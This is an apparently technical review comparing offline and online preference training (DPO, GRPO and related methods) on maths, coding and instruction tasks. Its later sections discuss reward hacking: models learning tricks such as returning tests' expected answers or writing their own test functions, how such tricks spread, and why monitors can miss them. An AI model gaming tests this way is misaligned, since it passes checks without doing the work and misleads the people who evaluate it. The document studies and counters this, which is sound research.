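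Lanchantin and colleagues also found that DPO's results barely changed when they averaged its loss over every combination of a right and a wrong answer to each problem, instead of training on only two of the answers. GRPO scored higher on Math500 with groups of eight answers (58.1%) than with groups of four (55.7%), but groups of twelve brought no further gain (57.6%).

Refreshing the samples every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update. One pass over the training problems takes about 4,000 updates, so this is still about 40 refreshes per pass. There were no runs with a schedule between every 100 updates and never, so we can't tell how few refreshes would have been enough.

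The runs differed in their reference model as well as in the age of their samples. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model whenever they refreshed the generating model in the semi-online and online runs, but kept it fixed in the offline run. Updating it resets every margin to zero, so pairs that DPO had already learned to order regain their full weight, and the policy can move further from its starting point. This may account for some of the 5 points.

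### Open-ended requests with a scalar reward

The second experiment kept the reference model fixed in every DPO run. It used 1,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B, which gives each response a scalar score. GRPO used the scores directly, while DPO paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Two versions of GPT-4 judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for response length, and on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of open-ended requests.

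| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

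(The published table has its column headings out of order. The order here follows the error ranges, which take a different form for each benchmark, and another table in the paper that repeats two of the rows. With the headings corrected, online DPO's average gain over offline DPO is 58% on AlpacaEval and 44% on Arena-Hard, close to the 56.6% and 45.6% in the paper's text.)

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 12 to 30 points, a wider gap than on mathematics. A moving reference model can't explain this gap, but repetition may explain part of it. Training ran for 1,500 updates with 32 requests in each, which is 48 passes over the same 1,000 requests. The offline model therefore trained on the same pairs in every pass, while the online model had new responses each time. An offline run with many more requests and fewer passes would show how much of the gap comes from repetition.

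Online DPO also beat GRPO in three of the four columns, by 4 to 8 points, even though it discarded the size of the score gaps. In the summarisation experiment by Gao and colleagues, however, using the size of the gap added 7 to 8 points. The choice of pairs may explain the difference, since Gao and colleagues compared two ordinary samples instead of the best and worst of a larger set. The comparison between DPO and GRPO also doesn't hold the distance from the starting model equal, because the KL penalty used a beta of 0.01 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO.

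### Keeping the training stable

DPO often diverged suddenly in these experiments. Lanchantin and colleagues found that raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser, helped. They used 10⁻⁴ for mathematics and 10⁻⁸ for the open-ended requests. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus epsilon. If epsilon is tiny and the gradient is close to zero, noise alone can produce a full-sized step. A larger epsilon slows training, but a higher learning rate can compensate.

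The mathematics runs could also collapse into very short answers. Early in training, the model's short answers were more likely to be correct than its long ones, so the preferred responses tended to be short. When Lanchantin and colleagues left the reference model fixed in online DPO, the answers kept shrinking and accuracy on the validation problems fell. Updating the reference model prevented this, and answers then grew gradually longer. On open-ended requests, answers grew longer because the reward model gives long responses higher scores. Refreshing only every 100 updates was too unstable on these requests, perhaps because 100 updates cover the whole set three times.

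On mathematics, the policy also became much less varied. The entropy of its next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, fell sharply in every run except offline DPO. The offline figure is misleading because it comes from stored responses that the current policy did not write. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably fix the loss of variety. This loss is a concern for both DPO and GRPO because a policy that answers a problem the same way every time produces more ties.

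### Why DPO on fresh pairs resembles GRPO

For right-or-wrong rewards, a short calculation shows why online DPO and GRPO performed so similarly on mathematics. Take a group of answers to one problem, and let p be the share that are right. Write g₊ for the average gradient of log π(y|x) over the right answers and g₋ for the average over the wrong ones. Leaving out the KL penalty, GRPO's update for the problem before any clipping is

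$$p(1-p)\,(g_+-g_-)\quad\text{or}\quad\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(g_+-g_-)$$

The first form uses reward minus mean as the advantage, as Lanchantin and colleagues do, and the second also divides by the standard deviation. When the policy equals the reference model, every DPO margin is zero. DPO's average update over random pairs of a right and a wrong answer is then

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(g_+-g_-)$$

For any one problem, the updates point in the same direction. In the online mathematics run, the reference model moved with the policy, so the margin was zero at every update. Beta affected only the step size, and nothing pulled the policy back towards the starting model.

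The remaining difference is how much each problem counts. In a group of eight, GRPO without division by the group's standard deviation gives a problem with four right answers 2.3 times the weight of a problem with one. With the division the ratio is 1.5, and under DPO the two problems count equally. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* likewise equates the group's standard deviation with the size of GRPO's update. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes GRPO as a contrastive loss with adaptive weights, meaning that it raises the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones by an amount that depends on the success rate. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO's success rate converges to a level above the reference model's.

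In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how closely GRPO resembles DPO by running GRPO with groups of two. If one answer is right and the other wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1, and the update has the same form as the DPO update above. This version kept 98.1% of the performance of GRPO with groups of 16, while generating an eighth as many responses. This is good evidence that a pair of one right and one wrong answer provides most of the information GRPO uses.

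Zhang and Stratos (2026) object in *ReNCE* that the contrastive framework in *It Takes Two* is too broad, since it covers any method that makes right answers more likely and wrong answers less likely. The exact match above holds only while the policy equals the reference model. Offline DPO begins with the same update as online DPO, but then its margins grow, its weights shrink, and its stored answers become less typical of what the policy generates. So the formula explains why online DPO matched GRPO, but not why DPO still did so well with 100 updates between refreshes.

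Lanchantin and colleagues did not test whether GRPO tolerates old samples equally well. They ran it only on responses from the current policy, because the usual proof for correcting older samples requires an advantage for each token, and GRPO has one for the whole response. Yao and colleagues, in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, argue that such methods can use older samples if the developer limits each policy update and shapes the mix of training data. Zhang and Stratos found that GRPO did substantially better with four or fewer updates per batch of samples than with 16.

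### Refreshing once per round

Before semi-online training, researchers usually refreshed DPO's samples once per round, as Xu and colleagues did in their safety experiments. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) applied this to reasoning, with pairs based on whether the final answer was correct. It also added a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred response. Accuracy improved over several rounds before levelling off. Lanchantin and colleagues tried the same term in their online and semi-online mathematics runs and saw no benefit, which they attribute to the preferred responses losing little probability even without it. This suggests that frequent refreshing may reduce the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found with stored pairs, although the two studies used different tasks.

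Later work compared several rounds of DPO with reinforcement learning. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and used a rule-based checker to form new pairs in each round. In the release notes for one resulting model, RLHFlow's *Qwen2.5 7B DPO*, they describe the performance as comparable to PPO's. That model went through supervised fine-tuning before DPO, so its result reflects both stages.

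Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, report an average of 48.2% across mathematics benchmarks after six rounds with right-or-wrong pairs. Models trained with reinforcement learning from the same base scored between 43.7% and 48.7%. These models also differ in their data and tuning, so the comparison is looser than the one by Lanchantin and colleagues, but it suggests that refreshing the samples a few times can be enough to match reinforcement learning. The starting model matters too, since one round of DPO barely improved Llama-3.1-8B.

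### Harder mathematics problems

The clearest disagreement comes from Zhang and Stratos, who trained the pretrained Qwen3-4B model with several methods on the same problems. Their DPO run took 16 updates on each batch of samples and used every pair of right and wrong answers in each group of eight. DAPO is a version of GRPO with looser clipping, dynamic sampling to remove ties, and a penalty for overlong answers. ReNCE, their own method, raises the probability of the best answers in a group relative to the rest.

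| Training | MATH-500 | AMC | Olympiad | Minerva | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 55.7 | 44.7 | 41.7 | 32.5 | 19.2 | 46.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 93.5 | 78.0 | 59.6 | 46.6 | 37.5 | 31.7 | 57.8 |
| GRPO | 92.5 | 73.8 | 58.5 | 44.6 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 |
| DAPO | 93.5 | 82.5 | 63.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 | 35.8 | 61.8 |
| ReNCE | 93.2 | 78.9 | 62.6 | 46.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 63.0 |

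Zhang and Stratos conclude that GRPO and DAPO significantly outperform DPO. But GRPO's lead comes entirely from the two AIME competitions, and DPO scored higher on the other four benchmarks. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 16.6-point gap on AIME 2025 is five problems. DAPO refines GRPO, yet it scored 12.5 points lower than GRPO on AIME 2025 and 5 points higher on AIME 2024, which suggests that these scores are very noisy.

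GRPO and DPO also differed in how fresh their samples were. GRPO took only four updates per batch of samples, and it trained on 200 batches compared with DPO's 80. DAPO is a fairer comparison because it had the same number of updates and batches as DPO and also removed ties. It led DPO by 4 points on average, or 2 points without the AIME sets. DAPO's other refinements may account for some of this lead. For example, the DPO run had no penalty for overlong answers.

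The disagreement with Lanchantin and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. DPO with refreshed samples kept up with GRPO in both studies on MATH-500, the only benchmark they share. If DPO has a real disadvantage, it is on harder problems and perhaps on longer answers, which could run to 6,656 tokens here but only 2,048 in the Meta experiment. Comparing answers is probably not the weakness, because ReNCE also contrasts good answers with bad ones and had the highest average. ReNCE also selects problems differently, keeping only those where at least half of the answers fall short of the best reward.

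Zhang and Stratos also question the Meta result because both DPO and GRPO scored below 60% on Math500. They attribute the low scores to training on in-house data, but the training data, NuminaMath, is public, and the starting models are a more likely reason. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 47.4% of the problems and Qwen3-4B solved 84.5%. The low scores leave open whether the result holds for stronger models, but they don't undermine the comparison between methods.

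### Instructions that a program can check

A program can also check instructions such as "mention this word at least three times". In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained Tülu 3 8B on 31,751 prompts with up to five such constraints each. They ran DPO and GRPO from two starting points, one with only supervised fine-tuning and one that had also been trained with DPO. IFEval tests kinds of constraints used in training, while their own benchmark, IFBench, tests new kinds.

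| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| With earlier DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored higher than DPO in every comparison, by 9 or 10 points on IFEval but only 3.4 and 1.3 points on IFBench. The 1.3-point gap is about four of IFBench's 300 prompts. From the second starting point, DPO seems to have lowered the IFEval score slightly.

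Pyatkin and colleagues call this a controlled experiment because both methods used the same prompts, constraints and checking programs. But GRPO trained on the model's own fresh samples, while DPO trained on stored responses from five other models, most of them much larger. As in the code experiments, DPO's targets were therefore responses that the model may rarely write itself. GRPO beat DPO trained on pairs built this way, but the experiment can't show whether DPO would have matched GRPO on fresh pairs from Tülu.

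The feedback also differed in form. GRPO's reward counts the constraints a response meets, so a response that meets four out of five gets a higher reward than one that meets only one. In the pairs, the preferred response met every constraint and the rejected one missed at least one, no matter how many others it met. The five models produced fully correct responses only 6% to 26% of the time. Of the cases they got completely right, 54% had one constraint and 2% had five. The models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones, so using several models supplied fewer of the missing successes than one might hope.

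*IFDECORATOR* (2025) challenges the view that fresh samples are enough. It tested DPO, iterative DPO and fine-tuning on accepted responses with synthetic instructions that a program can check. Sampling 64 responses to each instruction for the offline methods took more compute than generating responses for the online reinforcement learning run. None of the three meaningfully improved the model's IFEval score, even though iterative DPO refreshes its samples.

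*IFDECORATOR* explains the result by saying that too few instructions produced both a success and a failure. This cannot be the whole reason, because GRPO also learns nothing from an instruction whose samples all succeed or all fail. Online training may have gained from refreshing its samples more often, since an instruction that the model always fails at first can start to produce mixed results as the model improves. Iterative DPO would also benefit, but not until the next round.

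### Scale and the cost of refreshing

All the controlled comparisons here used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and differences between training runs could be as large as some of the gaps they report. Lanchantin and colleagues used "50 random seeds" for their error figures, and Zhang and Stratos used four repeats, but both sampled repeated answers from a trained model rather than repeating the training. The 5-point gap between stored and fresh samples appears in all four DPO and GRPO runs with refreshed samples, so it is easier to trust than the differences of a point or two between the online methods.

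Refreshing the samples does not always require generating more text. If training makes a single pass over the problems, the model answers each problem the same number of times whether it generates the responses in advance or during training. The extra work is in coordination, since the training process has to wait for new responses and the generating model has to receive new weights. With several passes, offline training generates much less text because it can reuse its responses. In the WildChat experiment, online DPO generated responses for about 48,000 requests, while offline DPO needed them for only 1,000.

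The number of responses per prompt also matters. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) treats 8 or 16 samples per prompt in each round as standard for iterative DPO. Its method samples far fewer and has the model correct its attempts to make better pairs. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, cutting GRPO's groups from 16 responses to two reduced training time by 79%. This implies that about nine tenths of the original time was spent on work that grows with the number of responses.

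Semi-online training reduces the waiting because generation doesn't need new weights after each update. With 100 updates between refreshes, many machines can generate all the responses for that interval in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 processors for training and eight for generation. They expect semi-online training to help more with larger models, where generation takes more of the total computing. They also suggest it for agents, since the policy could keep learning from finished attempts while longer ones are still running.

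## Experiments with several verifiers or a faulty one

The comparisons so far mostly gave each response a single score and treated that score as correct. But a program usually has to pass many tests, and someone has to decide how to combine the results. Verifiers also accept some wrong answers.

### Programs that pass different tests

Take three programs and three tests:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test fraction |
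|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail | 2/3 |
| B | fail | fail | pass | 1/3 |
| C | pass | fail | fail | 1/3 |

B and C pass the same fraction of the tests, but only B passes test 3. With that fraction as the reward, GRPO's advantages before dividing by the standard deviation are +0.22 for A and −0.11 for both B and C. The update therefore discourages B as strongly as C, even though C passes no test that A fails. If the reward requires passing every test, all three programs get 0 and GRPO learns nothing from them.

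*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a method called POLPO. In POLPO, one response beats another only if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more, a relation known as Pareto dominance. So A beats C, and B can't be ranked against either.

To train on such partial rankings, POLPO gives each response DPO's implied reward, s = β log(π/π_ref). The Plackett-Luce model then turns these rewards into probabilities of complete rankings. It draws the top response with probability proportional to e^s, draws the next from those that remain, and so on. The loss is minus the logarithm of the total probability of every ranking that agrees with the known comparisons. Here three rankings do, with B first, second or last, and their probabilities add up to

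$$\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_C}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula for a single pair, so the loss is the DPO loss on A and C, and B has no effect on it. With more comparisons, the loss usually differs from a sum of DPO losses. If A beats C and C beats a fourth program, DPO on all three pairs applies no net push to C at the start of training, because C wins once and loses once, while POLPO pushes C up a quarter as hard as it pushes A.

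A high total score can hide a failure on one test, as a toy experiment by Yamashita and colleagues shows. They trained a very small policy to fill in a FizzBuzz program, which prints "Fizz" for multiples of one number, "Buzz" for multiples of another, and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. Each input from 1 to 60 was a test. For the numbers 3 and 11, only the input 33 needs "FizzBuzz". After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy trained with GRPO on the fraction of tests passed was passing 98% of them on average but had a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right. The policy trained with POLPO had a 99.3% chance.

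Every method in the language-model experiments used eight fresh responses per prompt and one update per batch, so the experiments compare the losses and not the effect of sample age. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The last two columns come from a model trained on AceCode, another set of coding problems, and tested on the stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP.

| Training | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | APPS introductory | AceCode → HumanEval+ | AceCode → MBPP+ |
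|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| GRPO, all tests or nothing | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| GRPO, test fraction | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 | 70.7 | 62.4 |
| DPO on the Pareto pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| POLPO, ranked by test fraction | 42.0 | 67.4 | – | – | – |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 72.6 | 64.3 |

POLPO leads in every column, but mostly by small margins. Its lead on HumanEval+ is three problems out of 164, and the APPS and AceCode results come from one training run each. The average share of MBPP tests passed is stronger evidence, because POLPO leads the better GRPO version by about 4 points at both model sizes, with three runs per method.

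On these coding tasks, POLPO's gain seems to need both the Pareto comparisons and the joint loss. DPO on the same Pareto pairs, which also replaces the sum with comparisons, did worse than both GRPO versions in all five columns. POLPO's loss with programs ranked by the fraction of tests passed did worse than full POLPO.

Pairs did better on instructions with several constraints. Yamashita and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the constraint data that Pyatkin and colleagues released. DPO on fresh Pareto pairs met every constraint in 61.0% of cases, compared with 57.1% for GRPO rewarded for the fraction of constraints met and 61.3% for POLPO. On a second set of instructions, however, DPO and the same form of GRPO were nearly equal, at 89.0% and 89.1%. Pyatkin and colleagues had earlier found that GRPO did better than DPO trained on stored pairs from other models.

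POLPO still discards the size of each gap, and it gets no training signal from a group in which no response dominates another. A developer could form the same comparisons offline by storing each test's result instead of the total, but Yamashita and colleagues trained only on fresh samples.

### A summed score against a hard condition

When a score combines different qualities, their weights also determine what a model learns from the preference pairs. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to propose engine designs. A design succeeds if it is feasible (it can be printed and fits the available space) and its mass is close to a target. They sampled 16 designs for each of 1,000 requirements and scored them with two learned critics, one for feasibility and one for mass. For each requirement, they paired the top four designs with the bottom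 four, which gave 4,000 pairs.

One ranking added the two critics' scores. Another imposed a hard condition first, so that any design with a predicted feasibility below 50% ranked below all the others, and mass decided the order among the rest. An exact solver, which played no part in the training, judged the results by four measures:

- Feasible is the percentage of single samples that are feasible.
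- Success per draw is the percentage that also have the right mass.
- Supply is the percentage of requirements for which at least one of 16 samples succeeds.
- Answer is the percentage for which a fixed selection rule picks a successful design from the 16.

| Training | Feasible | Success per draw | Supply | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, equal-weight sum | 86.7 | 13.4 | 63.6 | 59.6 |
| DPO, feasibility weighted 0.005 | 65.8 | 25.8 | 64.9 | 57.1 |
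| DPO, feasibility weighted 0.1 | 86.7 | 31.2 | 82.1 | 77.0 |
| DPO, hard condition first | 80.4 | 31.1 | 80.7 | 75.8 |
| Second DPO round, equal-weight sum | 86 | 15.5 | 35.3 | 33.5 |
| Second DPO round, hard condition first | 88 | 35.6 | 63.6 | 62.1 |
| GRPO, equal-weight sum | 85 | 8.6 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| GRPO, levelled-off feasibility | 82 | 8.9 | 52.8 | 49.2 |

The hard condition gave more than twice the success per draw of the equal-weight sum. The feasibility scores were spread about ten times as widely as the mass scores, so they dominated the sum. In the pairs ranked by the sum, 65% of the preferred designs and 1.5% of the rejected ones were feasible, but the two groups had similar mass errors. The model therefore learned to make feasible designs of the wrong mass.

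A sum with a better weight did as well as the hard condition, although the two sets of training pairs shared only 15% of their pairs. But a good weight was hard to find. A weight of 0.005 was best for picking one design out of 16, yet it made poor training pairs because the designs in each pair barely differed in feasibility. Cieślak and Łubiński then tested an automatic rule for choosing the weight on a second task, selecting software for heart recordings on a small device. With the Phi model, training on the rule's pairs gave an answer rate of 52.3%, against 71.5% for the hard condition. The hard condition looks like the safer default, since it needs no weight.

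Training on new samples did not correct the problem caused by the badly weighted sum. Two second-round models started from the same model, which had been trained on equal-weight pairs, and learned from its new samples. Another round of equal-weight pairs reduced supply by 6 to 14 points, even on requirements where every design was readable, and made the successful designs much more alike. The hard condition raised supply on such requirements by 5 to 22 points.

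The online GRPO check was smaller and compared two rewards. One was the equal-weight sum, and in the other the feasibility term leveled off once the critic was confident. The second reward raised supply by 4.7 points but left success per draw practically unchanged. No GRPO run used the hard condition. GRPO did worse than offline DPO on the equal-weight sum, but it was run with only one recipe and a different learning rate, so I wouldn't read this as evidence against online training.

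### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

Unit tests often miss mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. In one of them, the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those accepted samples were wrong on inspection. Mathematics checkers instead tend to reject correct answers in an unexpected format.

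The reference model appears to solve the earlier coding problem 25% of the time. If a fifth of the accepted programs use a trick, such as returning the tests' expected answers, then 20% of the model's programs are correct, 5% are accepted but wrong, and the tests reject 75%. Correct programs and tricks get the same score, so with beta at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the shares of both by 2.84, to 57% and 14%. In theory, the ratio of correct programs to tricks therefore stays at four to one, whether training is offline or online.

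A network may not preserve that ratio, because one trick can work on many problems while a correct program usually solves only one. Suppose each round of online training doubles the odds of a correct program against a rejected one but quadruples the odds of the trick:

| Round | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Reported pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 1 | 30% | 15% | 44% |
| 2 | 34% | 34% | 68% |
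| 3 | 29% | 58% | 86% |
| 4 | 19% | 76% | 96% |

The reported pass rate rises in every round, but the true pass rate rises at first and then falls below its starting value. DPO on refreshed pairs would have the same problem, since two thirds of the preferred programs sampled after round 3 would be wrong.

In 1,000 pairs stored before training, about 200 preferred programs would be wrong, and training can't add more. The developer can also run stricter tests once on all 1,000 pairs. Rarer tricks may not appear in the data. If the reference model uses some trick once in 10,000 programs, there is a 33% chance that 4,000 stored programs include it. At that rate, an online run that samples 100,000 programs should produce it about ten times, and each success makes the trick more likely.

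Offline training can also exploit a faulty verifier. A model trained with DPO can learn the trick from those 200 pairs and use it more often than it appears in the data, and it can still drift to responses outside the data.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when the wrong share of accepted responses grows in online training. They assume a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, and model training as continuous gradient ascent on its reward. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the average gradient of the log-probability over correct, accepted-but-wrong and rejected responses, and q for the wrong share. It grows exactly when

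$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2>0$$

The first term is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours wrong but accepted responses over correct ones. It can also be negative, which counteracts the errors. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so errors that have become common tend to become more common still.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect such errors from the prompts, responses and verdicts alone, because these records would look the same if every accepted response were correct. The same reasoning applies to a stored dataset labelled by that verifier, so both offline and online training need another check on correctness.

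In the online experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, the type of error mattered more than its frequency. One study reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions at random, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another study, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In a study of weak tests, the tests missed some errors and inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed.

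### Learning only from rejections

A failed test is usually stronger evidence that a program is wrong than a passed test is that it is right. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this by checking Qwen3-4B's programs with the few public tests that accompany each problem. Every rejected program was wrong, but so were 21% of the accepted ones on CodeContests, 24% on LiveCodeBench and 65% on TACO, a third set of coding problems.

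Their method, NOPO, therefore never directly rewards an accepted program. For each rejected one, it minimises

$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where G is the size of the group and c is the number of accepted programs in it. The push against a program weakens once it has become less likely than under the reference model. If no program in the group passes, c is zero, so NOPO, like GRPO, learns nothing from it. Nie and colleagues' method did learn from such groups, but when Xu, He and colleagues removed the factor c/G, their results got worse, both on the training benchmark and on new ones.

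The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

| Training | CodeContests, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 | LiveCodeBench, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

NOPO is far better when a developer can draw many attempts and recognise the correct one. GRPO is better for a single attempt, by 10 points on CodeContests, even though about a fifth of the programs it initially rewards are wrong. GRPO can reduce variety even when the verifier is accurate, so these results don't show how much of its weakness over many attempts comes from the faulty rewards. A GRPO run with complete tests would help separate the effect of the faulty rewards from that of GRPO itself.

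DPO can't train on rejections alone, because it also needs preferred responses, and those would come from the verifier's unreliable acceptances. NOPO's loss comes from a method for making a model forget a fixed set of examples, so NOPO could in principle train on stored rejected programs. But Xu, He and colleagues tested it only on fresh samples.

### Stronger checks on a limited budget

Another option is to recheck some of the accepted programs with a stricter verifier that takes more resources to run. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which programs to recheck during GRPO. In its LeetCode task, a model can define its own test function, which the grader runs. The stricter verifier is the problem's real test suite.

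GRPO reinforces a trick most when the verifier accepts few other programs in the group. In a group of 16, an accepted program has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only one accepted, but 0.56 if twelve are accepted. The method therefore rechecks accepted programs one whole group at a time, starting with the groups that have the fewest, until it has rechecked about a third of all accepted programs.

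The reward for a detected trick also matters. Suppose four programs in the group use the trick and the other twelve fail honestly. In the LeetCode task, an accepted program gets 3.5 and a failing one 0.5, so each trick has an advantage of +1.68. Lowering the tricks' reward to 0.5 would make all 16 rewards equal, and GRPO would learn nothing from the group. The method instead lowers it to −2.5, as far below the failure reward as 3.5 is above it, so each trick's advantage becomes −1.68. I think the DPO equivalent would be a pair in which an honest failure is preferred to the trick.

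Training began from a Qwen3-4B model that already used tricks in about 24% of its programs. The table gives that rate for the last ten of 40 training steps.

| Rechecking | Programs using a trick |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random groups | 36–52% |
| Random programs | 46–56% |
| Groups with the fewest accepted programs first | near zero |

The last method used about half as many strong checks as the random ones, because its budget shrank as tricks disappeared. It failed with a budget of a tenth of the accepted programs but worked with a fifth. Accuracy on held-out LeetCode problems was not detectably higher than with random groups. On a second task, an arithmetic puzzle, accuracy was 5.3 points higher in the only run compared. Li, Wang and colleagues assume that the stronger check is always right, but a model could learn to exploit a check that makes mistakes.

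Fresh samples can also make an accurate verifier look poor. Cieślak and Łubiński measure a checker by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. Once a model has learned to make feasible designs, most of its failures are feasible designs with the wrong mass, and even a perfect feasibility checker gives them the same score as a success. Its AUC is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures that are feasible. In the engine task, the AUC fell from 0.83 to about 0.51 after training, although the checker made no errors.

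A developer who reacted by retraining the checker on new samples could damage it. On the heart-recording task, retraining on overall success lowered the checker's AUC for its own condition from 1.00 to between 0.52 and 0.91, measured on the original model's outputs. Labelling the new samples for the right condition and mixing in samples from before training kept the AUC at 1.00. The stored samples help because they contain failures that the improved model no longer makes.

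### The missing comparison

None of these experiments trains the same model offline and online under the same verifier errors. The studies of POLPO, NOPO and rechecking use only fresh samples. Cieślak and Łubiński ran both offline DPO and GRPO with the same critics, but they studied how to combine the scores and did not vary the critics' errors. Length bias was stronger under DPO than under QRPO, which suggests that pairs can amplify a flaw in the scores, but both methods trained offline.

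*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) comes closest to linking the two settings. It reports that more conservative offline training, using DPO on stored pairs, makes reward hacking worse in a later online stage. Because it studies the two stages in sequence, it doesn't show which one would exploit a faulty verifier more if used alone.

A direct experiment would use the same weak tests to train models with DPO on stored pairs, DPO at several refresh intervals, and GRPO. It would then grade every model with tests that none of them trained on. The comparison should be between models with the same pass rate on the weak tests. Otherwise, offline training might look safer only because it had optimised the faulty score less.

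## What developers of large models report doing

Most of the controlled comparisons used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of larger models seldom publish such comparisons, but their technical reports describe the training stages they settled on. These reports are good evidence that a sequence of stages worked for one team, but weaker evidence that each stage was necessary, because the stages differ in data and compute and teams seldom write up what failed. The leading closed laboratories disclose little about their training, so nearly all the evidence comes from models with published weights.

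Even the most open releases omit some training details. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) published the data, code and weights of its OLMo 2 models. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which repeated the later training stages on a small OLMo 2 model, notes that the logged settings of AI2's reinforcement learning runs are not public. AI2's run names give learning rates of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and 9 × 10⁻⁷, but its commands set 5 × 10⁻⁷.

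### From rounds of preferences to rule-based rewards

In late 2023, Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* asked whether pairs built from code-execution or toxicity scores would work with DPO. If not, it concluded, "we will always need an RL-based alternative". The post also quotes the developers of Starling, a 7-billion-parameter model, who saw no significant improvement when they tried DPO on a model that had already had offline preference training. They suggested using offline training to create a strong initial model and online reinforcement learning to improve it further.

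Meta used only DPO for the preference stage of Llama 3 (2024). In each of six rounds, annotators compared responses from the latest models, and Meta fine-tuned the model and ran DPO, mostly on recent comparisons. This is semi-online training in which the models generating the responses are updated only a few times. Meta also used unit tests to help filter synthetic programming examples for fine-tuning. It tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute at this scale and performed better, especially at following instructions.

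DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) made verifier scores central to training. DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model. The reward came from rules that checked the final answer, ran code against tests and enforced an output format. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 15.6% to over 70%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because the policy could exploit them. R1 itself was trained with two stages of reinforcement learning, with fine-tuning before each, but without DPO.

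### Qwen2.5 turned test results into pairs

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used verifier scores for DPO and people's preferences for online reinforcement learning, the reverse of what developers usually do. After fine-tuning the model on more than a million examples, the team had it answer new questions in mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and instruction following. The team checked the responses by running code and matching answers, then used those that passed as the preferred responses for DPO and those that failed as the rejected ones. It then trained the model for one pass over the resulting pairs, which numbered about 150,000.

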